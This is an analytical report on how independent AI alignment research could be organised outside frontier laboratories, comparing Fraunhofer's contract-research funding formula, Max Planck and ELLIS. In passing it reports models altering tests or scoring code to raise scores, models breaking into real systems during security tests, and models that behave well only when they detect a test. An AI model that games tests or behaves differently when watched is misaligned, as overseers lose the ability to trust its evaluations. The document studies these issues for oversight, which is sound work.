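# Institutional designs for independent alignment research outside frontier laboratories

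## What independent alignment research needs from an institution

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. Much of it happens inside frontier laboratories, the handful of companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train frontier models. Frontier models are the most capable AI models of the day, released or not. Universities, nonprofits and government institutes also do alignment research. Their research is independent if no frontier laboratory decides its questions, methods or publication.

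Independence in this sense means control over the research, so a group can take a laboratory's money and remain independent. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute set up. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the grant will not influence how the fund selects projects. If that holds, the projects are still independent. A university group that let a sponsor veto its papers would not be independent, even though it works outside the frontier laboratories.

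### An example: the goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models kept putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, a habit nobody had asked for. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts how the company's staff found the cause.

The first clue was that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses to users but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Staff then looked at reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a scoring rule (the reward) makes high-scoring outputs more likely. They compared answers to the same problems with and without the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creatures higher. As goblins became more common under the Nerdy setting, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it,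 and OpenAI found many of them in the example answers it used to train GPT-5.5. The company removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause, and it had the same habit.

A model's mentions of goblins are harmless, but if a reward accidentally taught a model to deceive, the deception could spread in the same way and would be much harder to spot than a funny word. The investigation relied on production traffic, reward scores, outputs saved during training, and fine-tuning data. An outsider without this material could have counted the goblins, but it is hard to see how they could have traced them to the reward.

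### Where a laboratory's own research falls short

Frontier laboratories have an advantage, so the case for doing alignment research elsewhere must depend on what they are likely to leave out.

Commercial secrecy is one cause. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, described policy, communications and legal staff checking papers closely for unflattering implications. The employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper that may never get clearance. That is one person's account, and the goblin report shows that OpenAI does publish some embarrassing findings. But the published record can't settle how large the effect is, because it doesn't include projects that nobody started. Some secrecy is also reasonable, because details of a safeguard can help people get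 around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a way to work within that secrecy, in which outside auditors see non-public information under secure conditions and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

The choice of questions is harder to judge. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. The universities had written about twice as many as the companies, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew far more citations than any one university. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial use. Strauss and colleagues partly blame commercial motives, but the figure for the universities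 was only 6%, and academics have no product to protect. Academics probably study these matters so little in large part because they lack data on how people use deployed models.

These numbers also can't show whether laboratories neglect questions *within* alignment, and the best evidence on that is testimony. Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment theory that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, argues that safety research in the laboratories has collapsed into too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, and that people who join with other plans tend to get pulled into urgent work. Resolution was using this argument to recruit and raise money. OpenAI had no such motive but concedes much of the argument. It wrote that laboratories have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry, and that conceptual and "blue-sky" ideas may not fit any one organisation's roadmap.

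Developers also have a stake in what alignment research finds. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured flattery in 11 models from outside the companies that make them. One test used 2,000 forum posts in which people described a quarrel and readers voted that the writer was wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. In two further experiments with 1,604 participants, people who got flattering answers about a personal conflict felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends. They also rated those answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. A company that measured this properly would be documenting a fault that its customers like. The study gives a reason to want someone outside the company to look for such faults, though it doesn't show that any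 laboratory has buried such a finding.

Resolution's founders say that they "might need to yell" if they find only obstacles to alignment, and that this is easier from outside the frontier laboratories. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the new organisation in *Import AI 461* partly because it could raise the alarm about frontier laboratories, including his own.

### Theory, experiments and measurement

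"Alignment research" covers work with very different needs, and an institute that suits one kind may be useless for another.

Theorists study what one can know about an AI system before building it. A typical goal is an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough training time and data. Such proofs exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for the neural networks behind today's models. One method they study is debate, in which two AI systems argue and a judge picks the winner. Showing that the best strategies in this game are safe is of little use without also showing that practical training reaches those strategies.

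Alignment research draws on many disciplines. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the fields in the Alignment Project's first round, which attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. There is clearly enough interest, but Resolution reports a shortage of experienced people who can found and lead teams. Theorists need a host that offers long appointments, freedom to follow an idea that may fail, and colleagues close by. Resolution points out that groups that exchange ideas every six months will have very few exchanges if superintelligence is a few years away.

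Alignment theory used to need little computing power, but AI models can now do research mathematics, and theorists want to use them extensively. Resolution plans to spend heavily on model use and on processors for small and medium-sized experiments, though not on large training runs. It also expects that laboratories may withhold their newest models from organisations without good security. A mathematics institute with light security and a modest computing budget is therefore a less obvious home for alignment theory than it was a few years ago.

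Experiments on models are more demanding. Changing a model or its training and studying the effects takes more than a chat window. Depending on the question, a researcher may need the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), its internal activity, earlier versions saved during training, or the rewards and data that shaped it. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, supply the first two but rarely the rest, and a result on them may not carry over to a frontier model. Outsiders can also train their own models without a laboratory's permission. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, for example, have an Alignment Project grant to test a training algorithm whose results should be easier to predict. But the scale of such work is limited. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 graphics processors and hundreds of millions of dollars in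 computing, according to Transformer. The host of an experimental group therefore has to provide engineers, hardware, security and someone who can negotiate with a laboratory.

Measurement means finding out how capable, reliable or dangerous a given model is. The flattery study shows that outsiders can do some of this with ordinary access to released products. It is harder to produce a score that means the same thing to everybody. NIST, the US standards and measurement institute, notes that a test's tasks and scoring must capture what the tester intended and must resist gaming by the model. It cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, which caught models altering the tests or the scoring code to raise their scores. If two institutes handle such cheating differently, their scores for the same model aren't comparable.

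Government institutes have started to work on this together. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is the first joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The UK AI Security Institute expects that agreeing on methods will make evaluations easier to compare.

Measurement also depends on trust, and outside scrutiny can improve even a company's own count. In July 2026, after an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In August, staff assembling material for METR came across transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth incident in them. A measurement group can manage with fewer brilliant theorists, but it needs a host that will keep its methods stable for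 years, publish unwelcome results, and have no competing product.

### Four criteria

To compare institutions, one needs questions with checkable answers.

Two measures of **funding stability** are how long the money is committed for and what share comes from the largest funder. An institution can do well on one and poorly on the other. In July 2026 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million, of which $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. All of it comes from a single source, so the largest funder's share is 100%. The Alignment Project drew more than £27 million from governments, companies and charities, about a fifth of it from OpenAI. Despite this range of funders, it has told applicants that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

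**Staff retention** covers who leaves, when, and where they go. A count of departures leaves out most of what matters. Losing a research director halfway through a project is worse than losing a junior researcher at the end of one, and who bears the loss depends on where the person goes. Resolution's founders include Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and other members of the institute's alignment team. Their departure was a serious loss for the institute but no loss for independent research as a whole. If they had joined a frontier laboratory, it would have been a loss for both.

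**Access** raises three questions: which models researchers can study, how deeply, and who can withdraw permission. Permission to test a model before its release, called pre-deployment access, may still be shallow if it allows only prompts and answers. Researchers can study an open-weight model in more depth, and nobody can revoke that access once they have downloaded it, but it is usually not the model people worry about most. For frontier models, the company can withdraw permission, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that outside evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies. Resolution also expects cases where a laboratory is not the only party deciding who gets a model.

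Whether research is independent depends on who chooses the questions, who pays, and who can stop publication. According to Kalkar and colleagues, frontier laboratories largely control all three in evaluation today. Payment includes in-kind support (computing power, model use or staff time). *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on monitoring AI systems for loss of control, treats such support as a practical necessity and recommends explicit agreements to keep it from influencing priorities or publication. Research funded outside industry can also lack independence. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes a nonprofit scene that relies on a small circle of like-minded donors, with a risk of groupthink.

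Access and independence are the two needs most likely to conflict, because the party that grants access is also the one that threatens independence. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) suggests using nonprofits as intermediaries to provide industry resources without commercial influence. Whether nonprofits can do this depends on the terms of their agreements with industry.

### Models to borrow and forms that exist

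Other sciences have faced versions of this problem, and Europe in particular has built lasting institutions to deal with it. Contract research organisations, such as Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, work on problems that clients bring and pay for. The client and the institute agree on what the institute will deliver and who may use it. The institute also receives base funding, which is yearly public money not tied to any project, so it can build up skills before a client asks for them. Working for clients keeps researchers close to practical needs, but it also lets the client choose the question, which is awkward if the client is a frontier laboratory.

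A public body funds a basic-science institute year after year, and the scientists decide what to study. The Max Planck Society in Germany builds its institutes around leading researchers. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, also provides shared machines that no university could afford. Theoretical alignment research would clearly fit in such an institute. It is less clear how the institute would get access to frontier models, because alignment researchers don't own them the way physicists own their accelerator.

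A standards and metrology body produces agreement on measurements and methods. National institutes for metrology, the science of measurement, maintain reference measurements, work out how uncertain a result is, and help laboratories check that their instruments match. Standards committees write down methods that companies and regulators can share. Such a body gains authority partly by giving up control over the outcome. For example, NIST proposes to write the first draft of a planned standard on AI testing and then have no more influence over the final text than a typical contributor.

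The organisations that do independent alignment research today developed largely without reference to these models. Some, such as Resolution and METR, are nonprofits funded mainly by donations. Others are government institutes, like the UK AI Security Institute, which combines public money with priority access to leading AI models. Universities and research societies also host their own institutes and centres. An early example is the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. Companies sell evaluation services too, and Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice.

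## Contract research institutes and the Fraunhofer model

The Fraunhofer Society in Germany is Europe's largest organisation for applied research and the best-known example of a contract research organisation. It has 75 institutes and more than 30,000 employees. Each institute covers a technology, such as lasers, ceramics or IT security, and nearly every director is also a professor at a nearby university. The institutes are not separate legal entities, but each keeps its own accounts and has to earn most of its income.

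In *Bridging the Gap Between Science and Industry* (2012), the Fraunhofer managers Klingner and Behlau explained the economics of contract research. Contracts usually cover the real cost of the work and rarely leave a profit, and Fraunhofer, as a non-profit, may not sell products in volume. So it can't pay for new research out of the earnings from old research, as an ordinary company does. Someone else has to pay for the three to five years of work an institute typically needs on a new technology before it has anything to offer a client.

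### Three sources of money

Base funding pays for much of the early research that companies may want in five or ten years. The federal government provides 90% of this funding and the German states 10%.

Public projects are the second source of funding. Ministries and the European Union announce a programme, institutes compete for grants, and the winners must spend the money on the work they proposed. If researchers find a more interesting question halfway through, the institute can't move the grant to it. The third source is industry, which pays for contracts and for licences to use Fraunhofer's inventions.

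Fraunhofer aims to get roughly a third of its funding each from industry, public and other project money, and base funding, but the actual mix drifts. In 2025 industry covered 31% of the operating budget and public and other project money about 40%, according to Fraunhofer's *Finances*, which leaves about 29% for base funding. Fraunhofer's annual report, *Innovations for People and Markets*, puts its total budget at €3.6 billion, including €3.2 billion for what Fraunhofer calls contract research. The rest went mainly to defence research, a few large special projects and new buildings.

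Fraunhofer uses the term "contract research" more broadly than usual, since its €3.2 billion total includes base-funded work that no client ordered. Industry revenue was a record €966 million, with €768 million from contracts and €198 million from licence fees. Public projects brought in another €1,254 million.

### The formula for base funding

The governments give Fraunhofer its base funding as a lump sum, and its management decides how to divide it among the institutes. In 2011 the sum was about €424 million. Klingner and Behlau report that Fraunhofer allocated 65% by formula, 15% through internal competitions and 10% for equipment. The executive board distributed the remaining 10% at its discretion, partly to rescue institutes in financial trouble.

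In millions of euros, an institute's payment under the formula was

$$F = 0.6 + 0.12\,B + g(I) + 0.15\,E$$

where $B$ is the institute's budget, $I$ its revenue from industry and $E$ its revenue from the European Commission. The interesting term is $g(I)$, the bonus for industry revenue. Its rate was 10% as long as industry supplied less than 25% of the budget, 40% between 25% and 55%, and 10% again above that.

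Klingner and Behlau's chart doesn't show whether the 40% applies to all of an institute's industry revenue once it reaches the middle band, or only to the part inside the band, as with income tax brackets. The bracket reading fits their other numbers much better. Suppose an institute has a budget of €30 million, a third from each source, and €1 million of its public money comes from the Commission. With brackets, the formula gives it €6.1 million, which is close to 65% of its €10 million in base funding. If the 40% applied to all its industry revenue, the formula alone would give it €8.35 million.

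These rates are from 2012 and may have changed. But Fraunhofer's *Monitoringbericht 2025* (2025), a progress report on its agreement with the federal and state governments, confirms that most base funding still depends on performance and that industry revenue is the most important factor.

The middle band presumably exists to keep institutes from earning so little from industry that they resemble university departments, or so much that they resemble engineering firms. Klingner and Behlau give 30% to 50% as the ideal industry share.

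### What happens when a client leaves

Suppose the €30 million institute loses a client worth €5 million a year and finds no replacement. Its other income stays the same, and it cuts spending until the budget balances.

| € million a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Industry contracts | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| Public projects | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Base funding: fixed amount | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Base funding: 12% of budget | 3.60 | 2.75 |
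| Base funding: industry bonus | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| Base funding: 15% of Commission revenue | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Base funding outside the formula | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| **Total budget** | **30.00** | **22.90** |

The institute loses €7.1 million, although the client paid only €5 million. Its bonus for industry revenue falls by €1.25 million. Industry's share of the budget has dropped below 25%, so the institute no longer earns anything at the 40% rate, which costs it €1 million. The other €0.25 million goes because it also has less revenue earning the 10% rate. The institute then has to shrink, and every euro it cuts from the budget takes another 12 cents of base funding with it. (If the 40% rate applied to all industry revenue, the total loss would be almost €9.7 million.)

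In practice the fall is slower. An institute can carry a surplus forward from a good year, though it must also repay a deficit. About a third of Fraunhofer's employees had short-term contracts in 2012, which Klingner and Behlau present as a way to adjust an institute's size to its market. The board can also provide rescue money, and in 2025 Fraunhofer introduced an indicator of each institute's viability to spot trouble earlier. But an institute that can't balance its budget must shrink. Physics Today's *Bridging academia and industry the Fraunhofer way* (2014) reports that Fraunhofer has very occasionally closed or moved institutes because they won too few industry contracts.

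A Fraunhofer institute's base funding is steadier than its contract income but depends partly on it. Anyone who copies the one-third state funding but overlooks the formula that ties base funding to contract income will expect much more protection from base funding than a Fraunhofer institute gets.

### Evidence that the model works

Fraunhofer exists to make companies more competitive, so the natural test is whether its clients do better. *Do Companies Benefit from Public Research Organizations?* (Comin, Licht and colleagues, 2019) combines Fraunhofer's confidential project records with a survey that follows German firms over time. The study had many projects to draw on, since Fraunhofer started about 6,500 a year with private firms between 1997 and 2014, according to ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington.

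Thriving firms may buy more research *because* they are thriving, which makes it hard to tell how much the research contributes to their growth. Economists usually deal with this by finding an instrument, which here would be something that changes how much a firm spends at Fraunhofer but affects its growth only through that spending. Good instruments are rare. Comin and colleagues constructed theirs from the data with a method from the econometrician Arthur Lewbel, which uses the fact that unexplained variation in spending is larger for some kinds of firm than for others. The method needs statistical assumptions that are hard to check.

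A study of Fraunhofer's contracts with firms found that a 1% increase in the size of a firm's contracts raised its sales growth by 1.3 percentage points and its productivity growth by 0.8 points in the short run. Over 15 years, the effects added up to 18% more sales and 12% higher productivity. The effects were larger for firms that contracted with Fraunhofer repeatedly, and for projects to create new technology rather than introduce existing technology.

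The size of these effects is hard to take literally. For a firm with €10 million in sales and a €100,000 contract, they imply that an extra €1,000 of research brings in about €130,000 of extra sales. Comin and colleagues also estimate that doubling Fraunhofer's industry revenue, which would have taken another €680 million, would raise productivity in the whole German economy by 0.55%. In an economy of more than €3 trillion, that is a return of over twenty to one. The study is decent evidence that clients benefit, but its estimates of how much they benefit are weak.

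Fraunhofer has also studied its own internal programmes, in which institutes compete for part of the base funding. One analysis covered research groups that received money for joint preliminary research between 2000 and 2021. For each group, it used machine learning to construct an artificial twin without this funding, then compared their later income from industry. Some groups gained nothing or did worse, but overall each euro of internal funding led to four euros of industry revenue within five years. The internal projects also produced more highly cited papers than Fraunhofer's other work, though no more of them per employee. Fraunhofer was evaluating itself, and a twin can't match everything that made a group's proposal attractive. Still, the result supports the idea of doing publicly funded work before seeking paying clients.

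The National Research Council's *21st Century Manufacturing* (2013) warns against overrating Fraunhofer's role in the success of German industry, which it also attributes to strong demand for machinery from emerging economies, a competitive currency and worker training. It adds that foreign observers tend to admire the funding model, whereas Fraunhofer's own staff give more credit to their networks of companies, universities and trade associations. A new institute could copy the funding model in a year or two, but Fraunhofer's networks took decades to build.

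Other countries have adapted the Fraunhofer model. TNO in the Netherlands also combines public money with contracts, but it agrees the programmes for much of its government funding with Dutch ministries, while Fraunhofer's management is free to choose research fields. A ministry that wanted alignment research could therefore request it more directly from TNO than from Fraunhofer. VTT in Finland is a state-owned company. Klingner and Behlau cite a comparison of Fraunhofer with TNO, VTT and an Austrian organisation, which concluded that, despite their contract work, such institutes need more than half of their budget from public sources to stay innovative, counting both base funding and projects.

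### Who would buy alignment research?

Fraunhofer has a broad market, and in 2024 it won about 830 new clients among small and medium-sized firms. Manufacturers provide 48% of its industry revenue, while information and communication companies provide only 4.6%, or about €44 million. Clients and partners in the United States, where the leading frontier laboratories are, paid a total of €40 million in 2025. An alignment institute would have to look for clients in that sector and country, where Fraunhofer has relatively few.

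Frontier laboratories are the obvious buyers because they have the models and the money, but there are only a handful of them. Klingner and Behlau write that Fraunhofer avoids depending on a few companies for large parts of its contract work. An alignment institute that sold mainly to frontier laboratories could hardly avoid such dependence, and the formula would make it worse. In the example above, the client paid €5 million, but its decision to leave reduced the institute's funding by €7.1 million. A laboratory in that position would have influence over the institute's public funding as well as its own payments.

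Apollo Research is one example of an organization that sells to these laboratories. It studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It started with philanthropic money, including a start-up grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (the funder is now called Coefficient Giving). It now tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before deployment and does joint research with them. Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, a profile of Apollo's chief executive, lists many models whose published safety reports include Apollo's results, from OpenAI's o1 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

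In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its charitable sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation, an American legal form for companies that may make a profit but commit to a public purpose. It cited fast-growing market demand for its safety research and evaluations. It also set up a separate product team and new governance rules to protect its mission. Growing demand does not establish how much Apollo earns, and judging how far it depends on frontier laboratories would require a breakdown of its revenue into laboratory fees, donations, investment and product sales.

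**Companies that use AI** are a much larger group. Apollo's product for them, Watcher, monitors AI agents that write code and can enforce a company's rules on what the agents may do. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes Watcher alongside a research programme on making such monitors more accurate, so the product and the research are closely related. Apollo can sell the same software many times and put the profit into research, though there is a risk that work on the product will displace the research. Fraunhofer has no such profit because it charges cost price for each contract.

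Companies that use AI already buy services from Fraunhofer, mostly assurance, meaning evidence that a particular system is good enough for a particular job. In 2021, Fraunhofer IAIS, an institute near Bonn, published a catalogue for assessing AI applications. Developers use it to analyse risks in six areas, including fairness, transparency and reliability, set criteria for each area and document what they did to meet them. Fraunhofer IKS in Munich works on safety cases for systems that contain machine learning, for example in automated driving. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe.

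This work is valuable, and the skills carry over to alignment to some extent. But a carmaker wants to know whether a vision system recognises pedestrians in the rain. It has little reason to pay for research on whether a frontier model would deceive its overseers, unless the carmaker uses that model where deception would do harm.

Fraunhofer also has some experience of training models. IAIS was one of two Fraunhofer institutes that led OpenGPT-X, a publicly funded project. The project built Teuken-7B, an open-weight language model with seven billion parameters, trained on text in the EU's 24 official languages. Deutsche Telekom now sells access to it. Researchers who train their own model have the data and intermediate versions that outsiders usually lack. But Teuken-7B is far too small to stand in for a frontier model, and Fraunhofer names access to large amounts of suitable computing power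 as the next big challenge for developing and using it.

**Regulators** are the buyers whose interests come closest to the public's. In 2025 the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, put out a tender worth about €9 million for technical assistance on AI safety. One of the tender's six lots covered loss of control over AI systems, the topic nearest to alignment, and others covered risks such as cyberattacks and manipulation. A single lot is a good contract for a specialist group but would cover only a small part of an institute's costs. All six lots together come to less than a third of the annual budget in the €30 million example.

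A Fraunhofer institute would also have a financial reason to prefer the laboratories. Under the 2012 formula, an extra €1 million from a frontier laboratory would earn a €400,000 bonus if the institute were in the middle band. The same sum would earn €150,000 if it came from the European Commission and no bonus if it came from a German ministry or a foundation. In each case the institute would also get 12% on the larger budget. These incentives make sense for an organisation that is supposed to serve industry, but they are close to backwards for alignment research. Anyone adapting the model would want to pay the highest bonus for work that regulators or other public bodies commission, and no bonus on revenue from one company above a certain share.

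### Do clients keep research useful?

Dieter Rombach, then director of a Fraunhofer institute for software engineering, said at a Fraunhofer anniversary event in 2014 that employees complain about the pressure to win contracts but that it "ensures great applied research", Physics Today reported. The results of Comin and colleagues are consistent with his view, since firms would be unlikely to grow faster after buying useless research.

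The argument depends on clients noticing when research is bad. A manufacturer who buys a coating that is supposed to reduce friction will find out fairly soon if it doesn't. A laboratory that buys a test for scheming may not. If the model passes, either it doesn't scheme or the test missed it, and the client can't easily tell which. The client does learn quickly whether the test was cheap, whether it delayed the release and whether the result was embarrassing. An evaluator who listens closely to that feedback could get better at satisfying clients without getting better at detecting scheming. (Whether paying clients actually bias results is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

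Clients also help by exposing researchers to real problems. Apollo's tests for OpenAI and Anthropic gave it experience with models that hardly anyone outside those companies could use yet. It would be hard to develop a good scheming test using only old or small models. So I think the claim is partly right for experiments and measurement, because clients keep the work relevant to current systems, though they are poor judges of whether it is correct.

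The claim mostly fails for theory. Laboratories are unlikely to commission a proof that will take five years and may not exist. Fraunhofer's own base funding wouldn't help much, because institutes choose even their self-directed research with future clients in mind. Fraunhofer's internal research and transfer programmes came to €150 million in 2024, of which €2.5 million went to Discover, the programme for risky blue-sky research. Most of the programmes are also meant to produce results that lead to industry contracts later.

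Contract research institutes are also tempted to take on routine work. Klingner and Behlau note that Fraunhofer could earn quick money from certification, testing and consulting, but that doing so would take it away from the scientific community and into markets where private companies already operate. An alignment institute would face the same temptation early, because testing a model before release is the service laboratories already know how to buy. Rerunning existing tests on new models would bring in money, whereas the institute would have to spend money to find out whether those tests still work.

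### Does anybody pay for findings that benefit everyone?

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves just as much for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it. A published method for detecting deception in AI models is an example. One laboratory pays the whole cost, and its competitors get the method free. Each laboratory would therefore prefer that another one paid, even if all would be better off with the method than without it.

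Contract research institutes usually restrict who can use a finding, either by giving the client exclusive use for its own purposes or by patenting the invention and selling licences. Fraunhofer insists on being free to use what it learns for other applications, and Klingner and Behlau say that negotiations over this are often a critical step. Fraunhofer's researchers publish their nonproprietary work, but publication isn't one of the main measures of their success. This compromise is reasonable for a machine part, but it defeats much of the purpose of a safety method, which does the most good if every developer uses it, including those that would never have paid for a licence.

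Some funders do pay for public goods, so the claim that nobody pays is too strong. Governments often do, and Fraunhofer's base funding is an example. The MP3 audio format came out of research on how people perceive sound, which Georg Rosenfeld of Fraunhofer told Physics Today others at first considered "weird" and "not useful". Philanthropists funded the start of Apollo Research. Even frontier laboratories sometimes contribute, as OpenAI did with its grant to the Alignment Project. A laboratory may gain from a public method if an accident at a competitor would bring regulation or public anger on the whole industry.

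An organisation with paying clients can also do public work. Apollo publishes research on monitoring and advises governments, and in 2026 its chief executive testified about misaligned AI before the US Senate. None of this requires a client, but Apollo's knowledge of the laboratories' models from its paid work probably helps.

The claim is right that clients pay too little for such findings, and that they pay least for the most general ones. A test of one model has an obvious buyer. A better way to test all models has several possible buyers, but each would rather wait for another to pay, and a theory of when tests can be trusted has hardly any. A contract institute can do the general work only as far as it has funding that isn't tied to a client, and under Fraunhofer's formula even that funding depends partly on having clients.

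## Basic-science institutes: Max Planck, ELLIS and CERN

Alignment theorists need long-term funding, which clients rarely provide. In Germany, the Max Planck Society offers it for basic research. Around 300 directors run its more than 80 institutes, which study subjects from gravitational waves to private law.

### How the Max Planck Society works

The Max Planck Society follows the Harnack principle, named after Adolf von Harnack, the first president of the Society's predecessor. It looks for an outstanding scientist and builds a department around that person. The new director decides what to study and whom to hire, and can drop a line of research without asking a funder. In theory, a promising field gets no department if there is no outstanding candidate to lead it.

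Scientists from the existing institutes search for candidates for director and ask outside experts to assess them. A candidate who accepts negotiates a yearly budget, staff posts and equipment, and then normally stays until retirement. Most institutes have several directors, who take turns managing the institute.

The German federal and state governments give the Max Planck Society a little over €2 billion a year in base funding. That covers most of its spending, a far larger share than at Fraunhofer. Directors can add grants from other funders, but a department survives even if its director wins none.

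Under the current Pact for Research and Innovation, the governments have also promised to raise base funding by 3% a year from 2021 to 2030, which adds up to 34% over the decade. Directors can therefore plan years ahead, but the increases aren't adjusted for inflation. Between 2020 and 2024 they came to about 13%, while German consumer prices rose by about 19%, so the money bought less.

The Max Planck Society reviews its institutes' research after it is done. Every few years a board of outside scientists, many from abroad, visits an institute, assesses its departments' work and reports to the Society's president. After a bad report, a director can lose part of the budget but rarely loses the job. The Society makes its larger choices when a director retires, because it can then close the department or give it to someone in a different field. In 2007 it turned its history institute in Göttingen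 into an institute for the study of religious and ethnic diversity.

The Max Planck Society exercises nearly all its control when it chooses a director. This gives excellent scientists decades of freedom, but the Society may have to live with a bad choice for 20 years. Alignment researchers worry about the next five years, so a bad appointment could last well beyond the period that concerns them.

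Outside review also needs enough qualified outsiders. Historians can easily find them, but many of the most experienced alignment researchers work at a frontier laboratory or recently left one. A review board of such people could give the laboratories some influence over an institute even if it takes none of their money.

### Evidence for long, loosely tied funding

The best-known test of this kind of funding is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compared biologists in the United States under two funders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, appointed investigators for five years and usually renewed them at least once. It let them change direction, and it funded those it dropped while they wound down their work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, mostly paid for specific projects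 over three to five years. A scientist whose project disappointed could easily lose the next grant.

Howard Hughes picks people who are already doing well, so a simple comparison would credit the funding with some of their talent. Azoulay and colleagues took 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on the NIH. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier careers looked most like those of the investigators. Then they compared how much each group's output had changed. In simplified form, the estimate is

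$$\text{effect} = (H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}}) - (N_{\text{after}} - N_{\text{before}})$$

where $H$ is the average output of the Howard Hughes investigators and $N$ that of the NIH group. Subtracting the second bracket removes whatever would have happened anyway as careers progressed.

The Howard Hughes appointment raised the number of papers investigators published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. It also led to more failures, with investigators publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for the papers' age.

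The study is convincing because the Howard Hughes investigators had more flops as well as more hits, as one would expect from people taking bigger risks. If Howard Hughes had merely picked future stars, their flops should have become rarer. The investigators also moved into new topics more than the NIH group did.

The weighting can only correct for differences that show up in the data, and the charity's selectors may have noticed promise that a publication record doesn't show. Howard Hughes investigators also had more money, so some of the effect may come from larger budgets rather than freedom.

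The result carries over to alignment best where researchers currently depend on short project grants, because someone with a two-year grant and a list of promised results has good reason to choose a question that will certainly produce a paper. It carries over less well to deciding whom to fund. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute could choose from many biologists who had already run successful laboratories, while alignment has few experienced team leaders. The study therefore provides little evidence about how giving untested researchers the same freedom would turn out.

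Citations are also a weak measure of progress in alignment. A biologist's finding is cited partly because other laboratories can use it, but an alignment method could be cited just as often and then fail on the next generation of models. Doubling the number of highly cited alignment papers would be encouraging, but nobody knows how much it would improve safety.

For measurement, the case is weaker still, because a director who can change direction at will may not keep the methods stable.

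### The ELLIS Institute Tübingen

The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, in Germany, is the closest institution to a Max Planck institute for alignment. It was the first institute of ELLIS (the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems), a network of machine-learning researchers. The private Hector Foundation pledged €100 million to it, and the state of Baden-Württemberg added funding. The institute's scientific director, Bernhard Schölkopf, is also a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which has a site in Tübingen.

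Three group leaders at the ELLIS Institute work on AI safety. Jonas Geiping arrived in 2023 and studies whether safety and security problems in machine learning can be solved technically. Maksym Andriushchenko founded the AI Safety and Alignment group in September 2025, which focuses on AI agents and rigorous evaluations. Sahar Abdelnabi joined a month later, and her group works on agents that people can steer and that cooperate safely with each other. All three also lead independent research groups at the Max Planck institute, according to the ELLIS Institute.

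They have a joint grant from the UK government, through the Alignment Project, to study test awareness, a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. The grant pays five full-time researchers for two years. If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, a good safety score is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

The group plans to publish recipes for "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so that they can study it. It also plans to release probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and code for steering, which means changing that activity while the model runs. These tools can be used together. For example, a researcher could train a model organism that misbehaves only when it detects no signs of a test, use a probe to find where the model represents "this is a test", and then suppress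 that signal during a test. If the model then misbehaves, the researcher has found a fault that an ordinary test would have missed.

Probes and steering require access to a model's internal activity, so outside researchers can use them on a closed frontier model only if the laboratory cooperates. The ELLIS Institute's promise to release everything as open source partly solves this problem, because a laboratory can run the code on its own models without giving outsiders access. The outsiders would then have to rely on the laboratory to report what it found.

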